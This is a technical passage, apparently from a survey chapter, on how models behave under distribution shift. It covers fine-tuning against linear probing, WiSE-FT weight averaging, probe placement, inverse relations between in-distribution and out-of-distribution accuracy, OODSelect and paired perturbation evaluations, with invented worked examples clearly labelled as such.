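Whether a domain is unseen depends on how broadly researchers define it. A wildlife camera installed next month will take new pictures against a new background, but a model's web training data may already include thousands of other night-time pictures of the same species. Researchers who claim domain generalisation should specify whether the picture, the camera or the kind of image is new to the model. For a closed model, outsiders can usually establish only that the picture and the camera are new.

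## How fine-tuning changes robustness

Two classifiers that start from the same pretrained model can have the same in-distribution accuracy and still differ widely under shift. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet in two ways with the same amount of computation. Both versions scored 81.7% on ImageNet, but one averaged 48% and the other about 61% across ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

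Even the learning rate can have a large effect on robustness. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in accuracy under shift, so validation on ImageNet would hardly help in choosing between them.

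### Fine-tuning against a linear probe

Full fine-tuning usually adds a randomly initialised linear classifier, called the head, to the pretrained network and trains both together. Linear probing trains only the head. Kumar and colleagues compared the two with a third method, linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which trains the head first and then the whole network. They chose the settings by in-distribution validation accuracy.

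| Test | Fine-tuning (%) | Linear probe (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six ID test sets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average of ten OOD test sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17, new kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches to three other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
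| FMoW satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. It lost on the two rebuilt test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2.

DomainNet inflates the probe's average OOD lead over fine-tuning, which falls from 6.9 points to 5.0 without it. On DomainNet, the probe was also more accurate on ID sketches (89.4% against 84.5%), perhaps because the training set had only about 20,000 pictures. Fine-tuning therefore did worse both ID and OOD on that dataset, so there was no trade-off between the two.

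### Why a random head does damage

Kumar and colleagues blame feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the pretrained features for inputs like the training data but not for other inputs, so one head no longer suits both. They prove this for a model with two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns an input into features and v is the head. The correct output is v\*ᵀB\*x, and pretraining has found features B₀ close to B\*.

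1. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and Y their correct outputs. The gradient of the squared training error with respect to B is 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, and training never changes the features Bu.
2. In the directions that the training inputs do cover, the features change as the model fits the data.
3. To be right in the unchanged directions, the head would have to reach v\*, which suits the pretrained features. A random head usually starts far from v\*, and in this model the head cannot move far without the features moving too.
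4. If the head does get close to v\*, the features in the training directions no longer suit it. Some error therefore remains in one set of directions or the other throughout training.
5. A linear probe keeps B₀. With perfect features and enough data, it learns v\* and is right in every direction. Fine-tuning from that head starts with no training error, so the gradient is zero and nothing changes.

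Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found the ideal features, B = (1, 1), for which the correct head is v = 1. In every training input, x₂ is 0. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and changes v and the first entry of B, b₁, until vb₁ = 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model now handles x₁ correctly, but it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). If the head starts at 2, it predicts 1.82. A linear probe, which keeps B fixed, learns v = 1 and handles both x₁ and x₂ correctly.

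The argument holds throughout training, so early stopping should not raise fine-tuning's OOD accuracy to the probe's. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test labels, in this experiment only, to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probe.

Their measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that ID features move farther, but the OOD features moved almost as far. LP-FT moved both only about 6% as far as fine-tuning did, which is better evidence that the starting head matters.

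The theory also requires good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained model on Living-17, fine-tuning beat the probe on OOD images, by 71% to 66%. Feature quality is hard to check in advance because the features must also work on the OOD data, which are unavailable in domain generalisation.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP starting from its zero-shot classifier instead of a randomly initialised head. Fine-tuning still lowered a ViT-B/16's average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 58.1% to 53.8%, so a random head cannot be the only reason fine-tuning reduces accuracy under shift.

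Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the zero-shot model, θ₀, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − a) θ₀ + a θ₁.

The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original. Trying another value of a requires no further training.

| a | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
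|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 80.1 | 54.6 | 63.0 |
| 0.40 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 53.8 | 63.5 |
| 0.50 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| 0.70 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 53.8 |

An equal average of the two models beats both on ImageNet and on all five shifts. At a = 0.45, the average scores 81.2% on ImageNet, almost the same as the fine-tuned model, and 63.3% under shift, 9.5 points more than the fine-tuned model.

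The best value of a is about 0.25 for ImageNet-A but 0.7 for ImageNet itself. Choosing a by ImageNet accuracy would give about 0.7 and an average accuracy of 60.6% under shift. Choosing it by the shifted test results would give 0.4 and 63.5%, but the extra 2.9 points would come from using the test labels, which is the same leak as in oracle selection.

Wortsman and colleagues also report an "optimal" a, which they choose separately for each test set. For ViT-B/16 this gives 82.6% on ImageNet and 54.6% on ImageNet-A, but no single model achieves both. The models with 82.6% on ImageNet score between 46% and 49% on ImageNet-A.

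"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends a = 0.5, an equal average of the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, when nothing is known about the new domain. Fixing the value avoids leaking test data each time someone uses the method, although the recommendation itself was made after these test results were known. It loses only half a point on the five-shift average, but it can do much worse. On YTBB-Robust, which tests consistency across video frames, zero-shot CLIP scored 95.8%, the fine-tuned model 66.5% and the equal average 89.7%.

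The benefit of averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' weights is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the head. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident under shift, and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each has more influence where it is more accurate.

This explanation does not cover the whole network, where averaging the weights of two separately trained models usually gives chance accuracy. WiSE-FT probably works because fine-tuning starts at θ₀ and stays in a region where the interpolated weights also give accurate models. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a fine-tuning method for which a middle value of *a* was not close to the best, and suggests that the fine-tuned weights may have left that region.

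WiSE-FT may help on drawings mainly by preserving what CLIP learned from drawings on the web. That explanation is less likely for camera traps, where zero-shot CLIP had a macro F1 of only 15.5 at new cameras. The fine-tuned model scored 39.9 there, and averaging its weights equally with zero-shot CLIP's still raised the score to 46.1. The score at familiar cameras also rose, from 52.1 to 55.8, so part of the gain was a general improvement. The satellite results are clearer evidence of robustness because accuracy in the worst region rose from 46.0% to 49.5% while ID accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

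### Later tests

*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) confirms that ordinary fine-tuning of models like CLIP lowers their out-of-distribution accuracy. The remedies have had more mixed results.

*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found that LP-FT consistently beat the other fine-tuning methods it tested. In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data, and each can then fine-tune it separately. On DomainNet, models whose features had changed more also lost more performance across all clients, as the distortion theory predicts. By contrast, *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found LP-FT generally ineffective for large pretrained vision transformers, and attributes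 this to the small amount of training data typically available for the new task.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' ranking, in which linear probing was more robust OOD than full fine-tuning. Across seven fine-tuning methods and six training domains, linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%), with the other methods close to full fine-tuning. Weaker features or smaller shifts in the 2025 study could explain the difference, but even so, linear probing is not always more robust.

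WiSE-FT still compares well in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026). With a CLIP ViT-B/16, it averaged 66.6% on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, against 60.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 64.7% for FLYP, which continues CLIP's original training with class names as captions. FLYP scored slightly higher on ImageNet-A, with 48.1% to WiSE-FT's 47.6%. But Wortsman and colleagues reported 52.2% on that set at a = 0.5 and 47.4% at a = 0.7, so which method scores higher may depend on a.

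WiSE-FT averaged 68.7% on a group of other datasets that the models classified without further training, compared with 71.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is surprising because WiSE-FT is meant to preserve CLIP's general abilities.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) copies the WiSE-FT scores in its table from Wortsman and colleagues instead of running a new test, so those scores add no independent evidence.

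### Where a probe should read the features

A probe can also do badly because it takes its input from the wrong part of the network. Probes usually use the output of the last layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared this choice with many others by training probes at eight points in every layer of 15 vision models, using 18 datasets. Each transformer layer applies attention and then a feedforward network, which typically expands every token's vector with a linear map, applies a nonlinear activation function and shrinks the vector again.

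The output of the activation function was the best place in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The output of attention was best in 7.4%, and the output of the whole layer in 5.9%. As a simple rule, Odonnat and colleagues suggest reading the activation in the last layer. For models with 307 million parameters, this raised average accuracy by 2.3 points for a supervised ViT, 1.3 for DINOv2, 0.7 for AIMv2 and 0.4 for DINOv3, a self-supervised model from 2025. The gains for DINOv3 varied a good deal:

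| Dataset | Usual probe on DINOv3 (%) | Gain from last activation (points) | Gain from best place (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 87.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| DomainNet clip art | 85.1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| DomainNet paintings | 81.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 77.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| DomainNet doodles | 61.0 | +2.3 | +7.0 |
| iWildCam | 67.1 | +5.8 | +5.8 |

The last column picks the best of 192 places by test accuracy, so it shows what is possible rather than what a user should expect. The activation also has the advantage of size, with 4,096 numbers per token in these DINOv3 and ViT models, compared with 1,024 for the layer's output. The first linear map in the feedforward network also produces 4,096 numbers and was best in only 0.4% of cases, but it computes them linearly from 1,024, so they give a linear classifier nothing new. The comparison therefore cannot show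 whether the activation does well because its features are better or because it has more of them.

Most of these scores don't measure domain generalisation either. For DomainNet and the corruptions in the table, Odonnat and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same style or corruption. A high score on sketches means the features suit sketches, not that a classifier trained on photographs would recognise sketches. The iWildCam result is more relevant, because the number of test pictures matches that of the WILDS test set from new cameras, which suggests that the probe was tested on that set.

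In a separate experiment, probes were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best place to probe moved to earlier layers, and its advantage over the usual place grew. The best place was again chosen using the test labels, so someone who doesn't know what corruption to expect can't tell which layer to probe.

The best place to read from was different in language models. Reading the normalised input to the feedforward network about 60% of the way through the model raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points across nine models and 24 text-classification tasks. Odonnat and colleagues chose that depth after seeing results on the same tasks.

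When they probed a ViT before fine-tuning, the middle layers worked best on data that differed greatly from the pretraining images. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer, so the later layers had adapted to the new data. But they tested each fine-tuned model only on the kind of data it had been tuned on, so the results don't show whether those layers had become worse for other domains, as the distortion theory predicts.

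## What an average over the test set hides

Most OOD scores are averages over thousands of images. This average can rise from one model to the next while accuracy on a large part of the test set steadily falls. The table shows three invented models tested on two groups of OOD images.

| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Group 1, 60% of OOD pictures (%) | Group 2, 40% of OOD pictures (%) | OOD average (%) |
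|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 56 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 45 | 63 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 40 | 70 |

After a probit transform, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and average out-of-distribution accuracy is 0.997, which fits the "accuracy on the line" pattern almost perfectly. But the model with the highest in-distribution accuracy is the least accurate of the three on group 2.

The average would still rise from A to C if group 2 were much larger. Accuracy rises by 30 points on group 1 and falls by 10 on group 2, so the average rises as long as group 2 makes up less than 75% of the test set. At 75%, all three models would average 52.5%.

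Researchers who know the groups can report results for each one separately, as WILDS does for regions of the world. But often nobody has recorded what distinguishes the groups, or even noticed that they exist.

### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

If the group whose accuracy falls is large enough, average accuracy on the test set also falls as ID accuracy rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues looked for such inverse relations in their 2022 paper, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Their main experiment used Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found no clear linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy.

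1. They took ten CNNs that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, and froze everything except the last layer.
2. They retrained the last layer of each network from scratch, with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs. This gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers.
3. They repeated the retraining with 24 classifiers at a time and an extra penalty that made the 24 differ from one another.

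With h for the frozen features of a picture and gᵢ for classifier i, the loss in the third step is

classification loss + λ Σ_h Σ_{i<j} ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h).

The gradient ∇gᵢ(h) shows which features classifier i's output depends on. The dot product is large when two classifiers depend on the same features, so the penalty pushes them towards different ones.

For nearly all of the ten networks, training the ordinary classifiers longer raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were so small that some of the trends are visible only in enlarged plots. The deliberately varied classifiers covered a much wider range, over which OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy at first and then fell.

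Wenzel and colleagues had earlier compared many architectures on many datasets and found no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues showed how a study could miss it. When they plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs, combining all ten networks, the inverse relation disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the classifiers had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Fixing the length of training had removed the variation that produced the trade-off, and pooling the networks had hidden what remained, because the networks differed so much from one another.

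A narrow choice of models can hide an inverse relation on a dataset like Camelyon17, but it can't explain every straight line in the literature. Miller and colleagues also varied the length of training, and the models still fell on the line for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. There is no sign of a hidden inverse relation on the rebuilt test sets.

Teney and colleagues found that ID and OOD performance were inversely related on four of five further datasets. One of the four, from Wild-Time, contains abstracts of scientific preprints in 172 categories, with ID and OOD data from different periods. They fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a small text transformer, on this dataset with several training methods. ID and OOD accuracy typically peaked at different epochs, and methods that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other.

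The result on Waterbirds is less surprising. This synthetic dataset has two kinds of birds on two kinds of backgrounds, and the test set reverses the link between them. The OOD score is also the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations, so it cannot show how average OOD accuracy behaves.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common inverse relations are. Where one exists, choosing a model by ID validation, the standard rule in DomainBed, will miss the models with the best OOD accuracy. They recommend tracking several measures, such as accuracy on several distributions, but this helps only if one of those distributions resembles the unknown OOD distribution. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem, because a larger sample has the same spurious correlations.

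### How much a spurious correlation has to change

Teney and colleagues also prove that an inverse relation can arise in linear regression. If a spurious feature changes enough between the two distributions, adding it to a model lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error. The following invented example shows how much change is enough.

Let y = x + ε, where x is a reliable feature and ε is noise with variance 1. A second feature is z = y + n, where the noise n has variance 1 in the training data and variance v in the test data. A model that uses only x predicts x and has a mean squared error of 1 on both the training and test data. The best prediction from both features on the training distribution is ½x + ½z. Its error is ½ε − ½n, so its mean squared error is (1 + v)/4.

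| Variance v of the noise in z | Error with x only | Error with x and z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 |

At v = 2, the shift has weakened the spurious feature z and raised the error of the model that uses it. That model still has a lower error than the one that ignores z, so a test with this shift would rank the model that relies on the spurious feature higher. The model that ignores z has the lower error only when v is above 3.

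Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks have shifts too weak to expose such reliance, and they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal it. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) write that for a test to expose the reliance, either the spurious correlation must reverse in the test data or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. The last row of the table shows a weakened signal. An example of a reversal is z = −y + n with v = 1, which gives the model with both features an error of 3.5 if x has variance 1.

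When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears, so researchers cannot use a benchmark that still shows the line to tell whether a model relies on spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified for that purpose. In their audit of datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, most still showed the line and only a few passed. One of the three domains in Colored MNIST has the required reversal by construction. For real data, they suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can break old links between features and diagnoses.

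Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients in its training data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, both at the training hospital and at a new one. A model that relies on the appearance of the lung detects 75% of all cases. A model that relies on the tube detects 98% of cases with a tube and 30% of those without, or 84% overall. The second model has the higher average at both hospitals, but it misses 70% of the patients who have not yet been treated.

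"Misspecified" is a fair description only if the test is meant to expose spurious correlations. A hospital that wants to know how many errors a detector will make on its own patients should test it on those patients, even if other models' results on them lie on a line.

The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because a benchmark can lack the line for other reasons, such as the lookalike test patches suspected on Camelyon17. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives another, a combination of noisy data and nuisance features, which have no bearing on the true label. A classifier can use such features to fit wrong labels in its training data. For a linear classifier, the paper proves that three conditions are sufficient to break the line:

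- The weights on the nuisance features it uses are between τ and M in size.
- The shift moves these features against their weights, by at least γ on average per unit of weight.
- The classifier's margins are small, so a modest change in score can change the answer.

If the classifier uses k nuisance features, the first two conditions imply that the shift lowers its score by at least γτk on average. With γ = 0.5, τ = 0.02 and k = 100, the average drop is at least 1 point, enough to reverse a positive answer with a score below 1 even if each feature has only a small effect.

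Stanford HAI reports that a research team recommends prioritising benchmarks without "accuracy on the line", a strong linear correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers who follow this advice should also check which feature changes in the test data. Otherwise they may pick a benchmark that lacks this correlation only because its data are noisy.

### Searching for the hidden group

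Accuracy can follow the line across a whole benchmark even when the relation is inverse for some of its pictures, like group 2 in the opening example. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search for such pictures with OODSelect, a method that needs no information about hospitals, weather or any other attribute.

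1. Train a large and varied set of models on the ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Run every model on the OOD test set. Let Z_ij be 1 if model i classifies picture j correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Decide on a number S of pictures to select, and give each picture j a weight s_j between 0 and 1. The accuracy of model i on the selection is Σⱼ Z_ij s_j / Σⱼ s_j.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

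 corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selection) + λ (S − Σⱼ s_j)²,

 where both accuracies have gone through a probit transform. The second term keeps the size of the selection close to S.
5. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

For the three invented models, a search for 40% of the pictures could return group 2.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The image models ranged from AlexNet to vision transformers, and the text models from BERT to GPT-2. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to tune it and 20% for the final test. They count a relation as inverse if the correlation is −0.3 or lower. The table gives the largest selection that met this standard for each dataset, with the correlations from their full results. VLCS combines four collections of everyday photographs, and CivilComments is a set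 of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. The last column shows a control in which they selected the same number of examples by how many models got them wrong.

| OOD test set | All examples | Largest inverse selection | Correlation, all | Correlation, selection | Rank correlation, selection | Correlation, hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
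| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

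The chest X-ray models, which decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, were trained on four collections and tested out of distribution (OOD) on a fifth. The inverse selection contains 77% of that test set. A separate plot gives correlations of 0.86 for the whole set and −0.60 for the 55,000 selected X-rays, so the exact strength of the correlation is uncertain, but it is −0.83 when 50,000 X-rays are selected.

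On PACS, by contrast, the search found only 250 sketches, or 6%. Sketches look very different from the photographs, paintings and cartoons used for training, so a large change in appearance doesn't by itself produce a large inverse group.

The Terra Incognita test set consists of pictures from one camera that was not used in training. A selection of 1,000 of these pictures has a correlation of −0.77. In the examples that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues show, the selected pictures include infrared shots and partly hidden bobcats, while those left out have bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. These examples suggest a reason for the negative correlation, since models that learned to use daylight cues would do well on the pictures left out and badly on those selected.

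A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, though, not how far. In the chest X-ray example, the selection leaves out 16,433 X-rays. Suppose accuracy on those rises by 40 points between a model with low ID accuracy and one with high ID accuracy. The average over the whole set can then rise only if accuracy on the 55,000 selected X-rays falls by no more than 12 points. The true fall could be much smaller. Anyone deciding whether to use the model with higher ID accuracy would need to know how many more diagnoses it would miss, which the correlation does not show.

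### Whether the search creates what it finds

A search through 71,433 X-rays for the ones that strong models get wrong is bound to find some. If models differed in overall skill but otherwise made their mistakes at random, OODSelect could still collect the X-rays that the strong models happened to miss. The correlation on those X-rays would be negative for the models used in the search, but positive again for new models, whose random mistakes would fall on other X-rays.

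This cannot be the full explanation, because the correlations in the table come from a final test on held-out models, which the search had not used. But many held-out models differ from a model in the search only in a hyperparameter or random seed, so they may share its peculiar mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore also split the models by family, so that ResNets, for example, appeared in either the search or the final test, but not both. On the chest X-rays, this changed the strength of the correlation but not their conclusion. They show this result only for that dataset, which also has the strongest inverse relation.

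The selections were not tested on held-out images. OODSelect returns a list of X-rays, not a rule for recognising similar ones, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether a new patient belongs to the group on which better models do worse. If the selected X-rays share a visible property, researchers could collect new ones with that property and check whether better models do worse on those too.

The rank correlations are a useful check against outliers, since they depend only on the order of the models. Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions do not change, but the table supports this for only some datasets. For PACS and for hospital 5, the rank correlation on the largest selection is positive, so a few unusual models probably produce the negative ordinary correlation. For a smaller selection of 15,000 pictures at hospital 5, both correlations are negative, at −0.58 and −0.71.

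#### Hard pictures and wrong labels

Salaudeen and colleagues use the control in the last column to argue that the selected pictures are not simply hard. They report that the hardest examples give correlations near zero. This is almost inevitable for very small selections, because every model gets nearly all of the pictures wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. Results for larger selections are mixed. The correlation is clearly negative for the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays (−0.44) and the 500 hardest pictures from hospital 5 (−0.51).

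At the sizes in the table, the control is convincing for the chest X-rays and the comments, where the same number of hard examples gives strongly positive correlations. It is much less convincing for Terra Incognita and VLCS, where difficulty explains much of the result. The hardest pictures in those two datasets give correlations of −0.22 and −0.23, compared with −0.40 and −0.33 for OODSelect, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.18.

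Wrong labels are a particular concern because they are enough to produce an inverse relation. In a task with two classes, a model that classifies 90% of pictures correctly will score 10% on pictures with the wrong label, while a model that classifies 70% correctly will score 30%. Wrong labels can't plausibly account for 55,000 of 71,433 X-rays, but they could account for some of the smaller selections.

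A change in the mix of classes could have the same effect. If models with high ID accuracy were more likely to report an abnormality, they would do worse on healthy patients, and a selection of mostly healthy patients would show an inverse relation. The chest X-ray selection does not have this problem, since 39% of its images have no finding, compared with 38% in the whole set.

#### What image-text models add

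Salaudeen and colleagues also tested image-text models zero-shot on the selections. The correlations between their accuracy on the original ID data and on the selected pictures were all positive:

| Selection from | Correlation for zero-shot image-text models |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
| PACS | 0.78 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |

They warn against reading this as robustness to spurious correlations. The models were not trained specifically on the ID data, so the ID and OOD images may be equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar if their web data included these public datasets.

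The result still helps in judging the search. If wrong labels caused the inverse relation, better image-text models should also do worse on the selected pictures. They do better, which suggests that the problem comes from what the other models learned from the ID data. The evidence is weaker for the medical images, where zero-shot models may be close to guessing. If they are, a perfect correlation on Camelyon17 could reflect how often each model answers "tumour" rather than how well it recognises tumours.

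#### Looking for a common property

The selections would be easier to trust if someone could say what their pictures have in common. Selections of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, which shows that the method is stable, but the pictures could still have nothing in common except the models' mistakes. They are not just the most unfamiliar pictures, because selecting those furthest from the ID data by CLIP's features often gave positive correlations.

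For the chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues compared medical records and report that a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, had a prevalence of 68% in the selection and 61% in the whole set. These can hardly be shares of all X-rays, because 68% and the 39% with no finding add up to more than 100%. Salaudeen and colleagues also say that better models do worse on patients with such conditions, but the higher prevalence in the selection doesn't establish that. The direct test would be to correlate models' ID accuracy with their accuracy on all patients who have a pleural condition.

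For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues had language and image-text models propose descriptions. The proposals for Terra Incognita included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible for a wildlife camera. For VLCS, which consists of everyday photographs, one proposal was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers call the results inconsistent.

They recommend running OODSelect on every new benchmark and using large selections as standalone test sets. Running it is a sensible check for anyone who can train hundreds of models. Using the selections as test sets has the same weakness as ImageNet-A, because it favours models whose mistakes differ from those of the models used in the search.

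### Equal drops, different changes

Averages can also hide opposite changes within a single model. When researchers corrupt a picture or photograph it again, they can compare the model's answers to the two versions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort these pairs of answers into five types. Here are two invented models tested on 100 pictures each:

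| Type of change | Original picture | Altered picture | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip (h) | right | wrong | 11 | 25 |
| Correction (r) | wrong | right | 1 | 15 |
| Persistent error (s) | wrong | same wrong answer | 15 | 3 |
| Changed error (w) | wrong | different wrong answer | 4 | 2 |
| Retained correctness (k) | right | right | 69 | 55 |

Accuracy is h + k on the original pictures and r + k on the altered ones, so

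drop in accuracy = (h + k) − (r + k) = h − r.

Both models' accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. Model D gives a different answer for 16 pictures and model E for 42. If the change to the pictures were slight, such as a little blur, most users would consider E far less reliable.

The two accuracies alone don't determine the number of harmful flips. With 80 of 100 answers right before and 70 after, anywhere from 50 to 70 can be right both times, so there can be anywhere from 10 to 30 harmful flips.

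Even the five counts omit how the model's confidence changes on each picture, which matters when a system rejects answers with low confidence. Wei and colleagues give an example with two pictures of the same class and a threshold of 0.8. On the originals, the model gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. On the altered versions, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, with the rest going to one wrong class. If the 0.9 became 0.6, the model's answer is still correct, but the system now rejects it. If the 0.9 became 0.2, the system now accepts a wrong answer in its place. The counts are the same in both cases, with one harmful flip and one retained correct answer.

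They prove that researchers don't always need every count when they have both sets of predictions but no longer know which ones belong to the same picture. To put limits on how many answers stay correct but fall below the threshold, researchers need only the number right both times in each class. The other counts don't narrow those limits, though they can help to limit how many accepted correct answers turn into accepted errors. Keeping the results for each picture avoids the problem and takes little effort. But the method requires two versions of the same picture, so it can't compare pictures from an old wildlife camera with those from a new one.

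#### Predicting which pictures will fail

Matched results can also help researchers decide which pictures to test physically. Wei and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that earlier projects had rephotographed, under 54 conditions on a screen and 162 in print. They applied nine artificial corruptions at two severities to the originals and ran 44 classifiers on all the versions.

For each classifier, they took the pictures it classified correctly in their original form and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class under the 18 corruptions. A low average marked a picture as risky. They then counted how many of the failures on the new photographs were among the riskiest 20% of pictures. The comparison methods ranked pictures by the classifier's confidence on the original, or by an average over 18 natural transformations.

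| Ranking method | Failures found, screen (%) | Failures found, print (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 20 | 20 |
| Confidence on the original picture | 58 | 36 |
| Average under natural transformations | 60 | 37 |
| Average under corruptions | 67 | 45 |

In both tests, the corruption scores found 9 percentage points more of the failures than confidence did. The gain is useful, but confidence requires no extra model runs and already finds far more failures than chance. When Wei and colleagues swapped the corruption scores among pictures of the same class, the ranking got worse, so the scores carry information about individual pictures and not just about which classes are hard.

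These figures are for mild conditions, under which the classifiers still averaged at least 40% accuracy. They also concern which pictures a given model will get wrong. Taori and colleagues asked instead which models are robust, and found that artificial corruptions were a poor guide to natural shifts. Wei and colleagues also report a different outcome when they combine the responses to make predictions about whole models. Photographing a screen or a print adds blur, glare and colour changes but does not change the object or its background. Success on this test therefore gives little reason to expect that corrupting old camera-trap pictures would reveal which animals a model will miss at a new camera.

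## Shifts in language and vision-language models

In text, a domain can be a source, a topic, a period, an author, a length or a prompt format. Several of these usually change together. Moving a model from news articles to doctors' notes changes the topics and authors and shortens the texts. Other shifts are narrower. The reviews and abstracts in Holzinger and Colletti's study differed in period, and turning an open question into a multiple-choice one changes only the prompt format.

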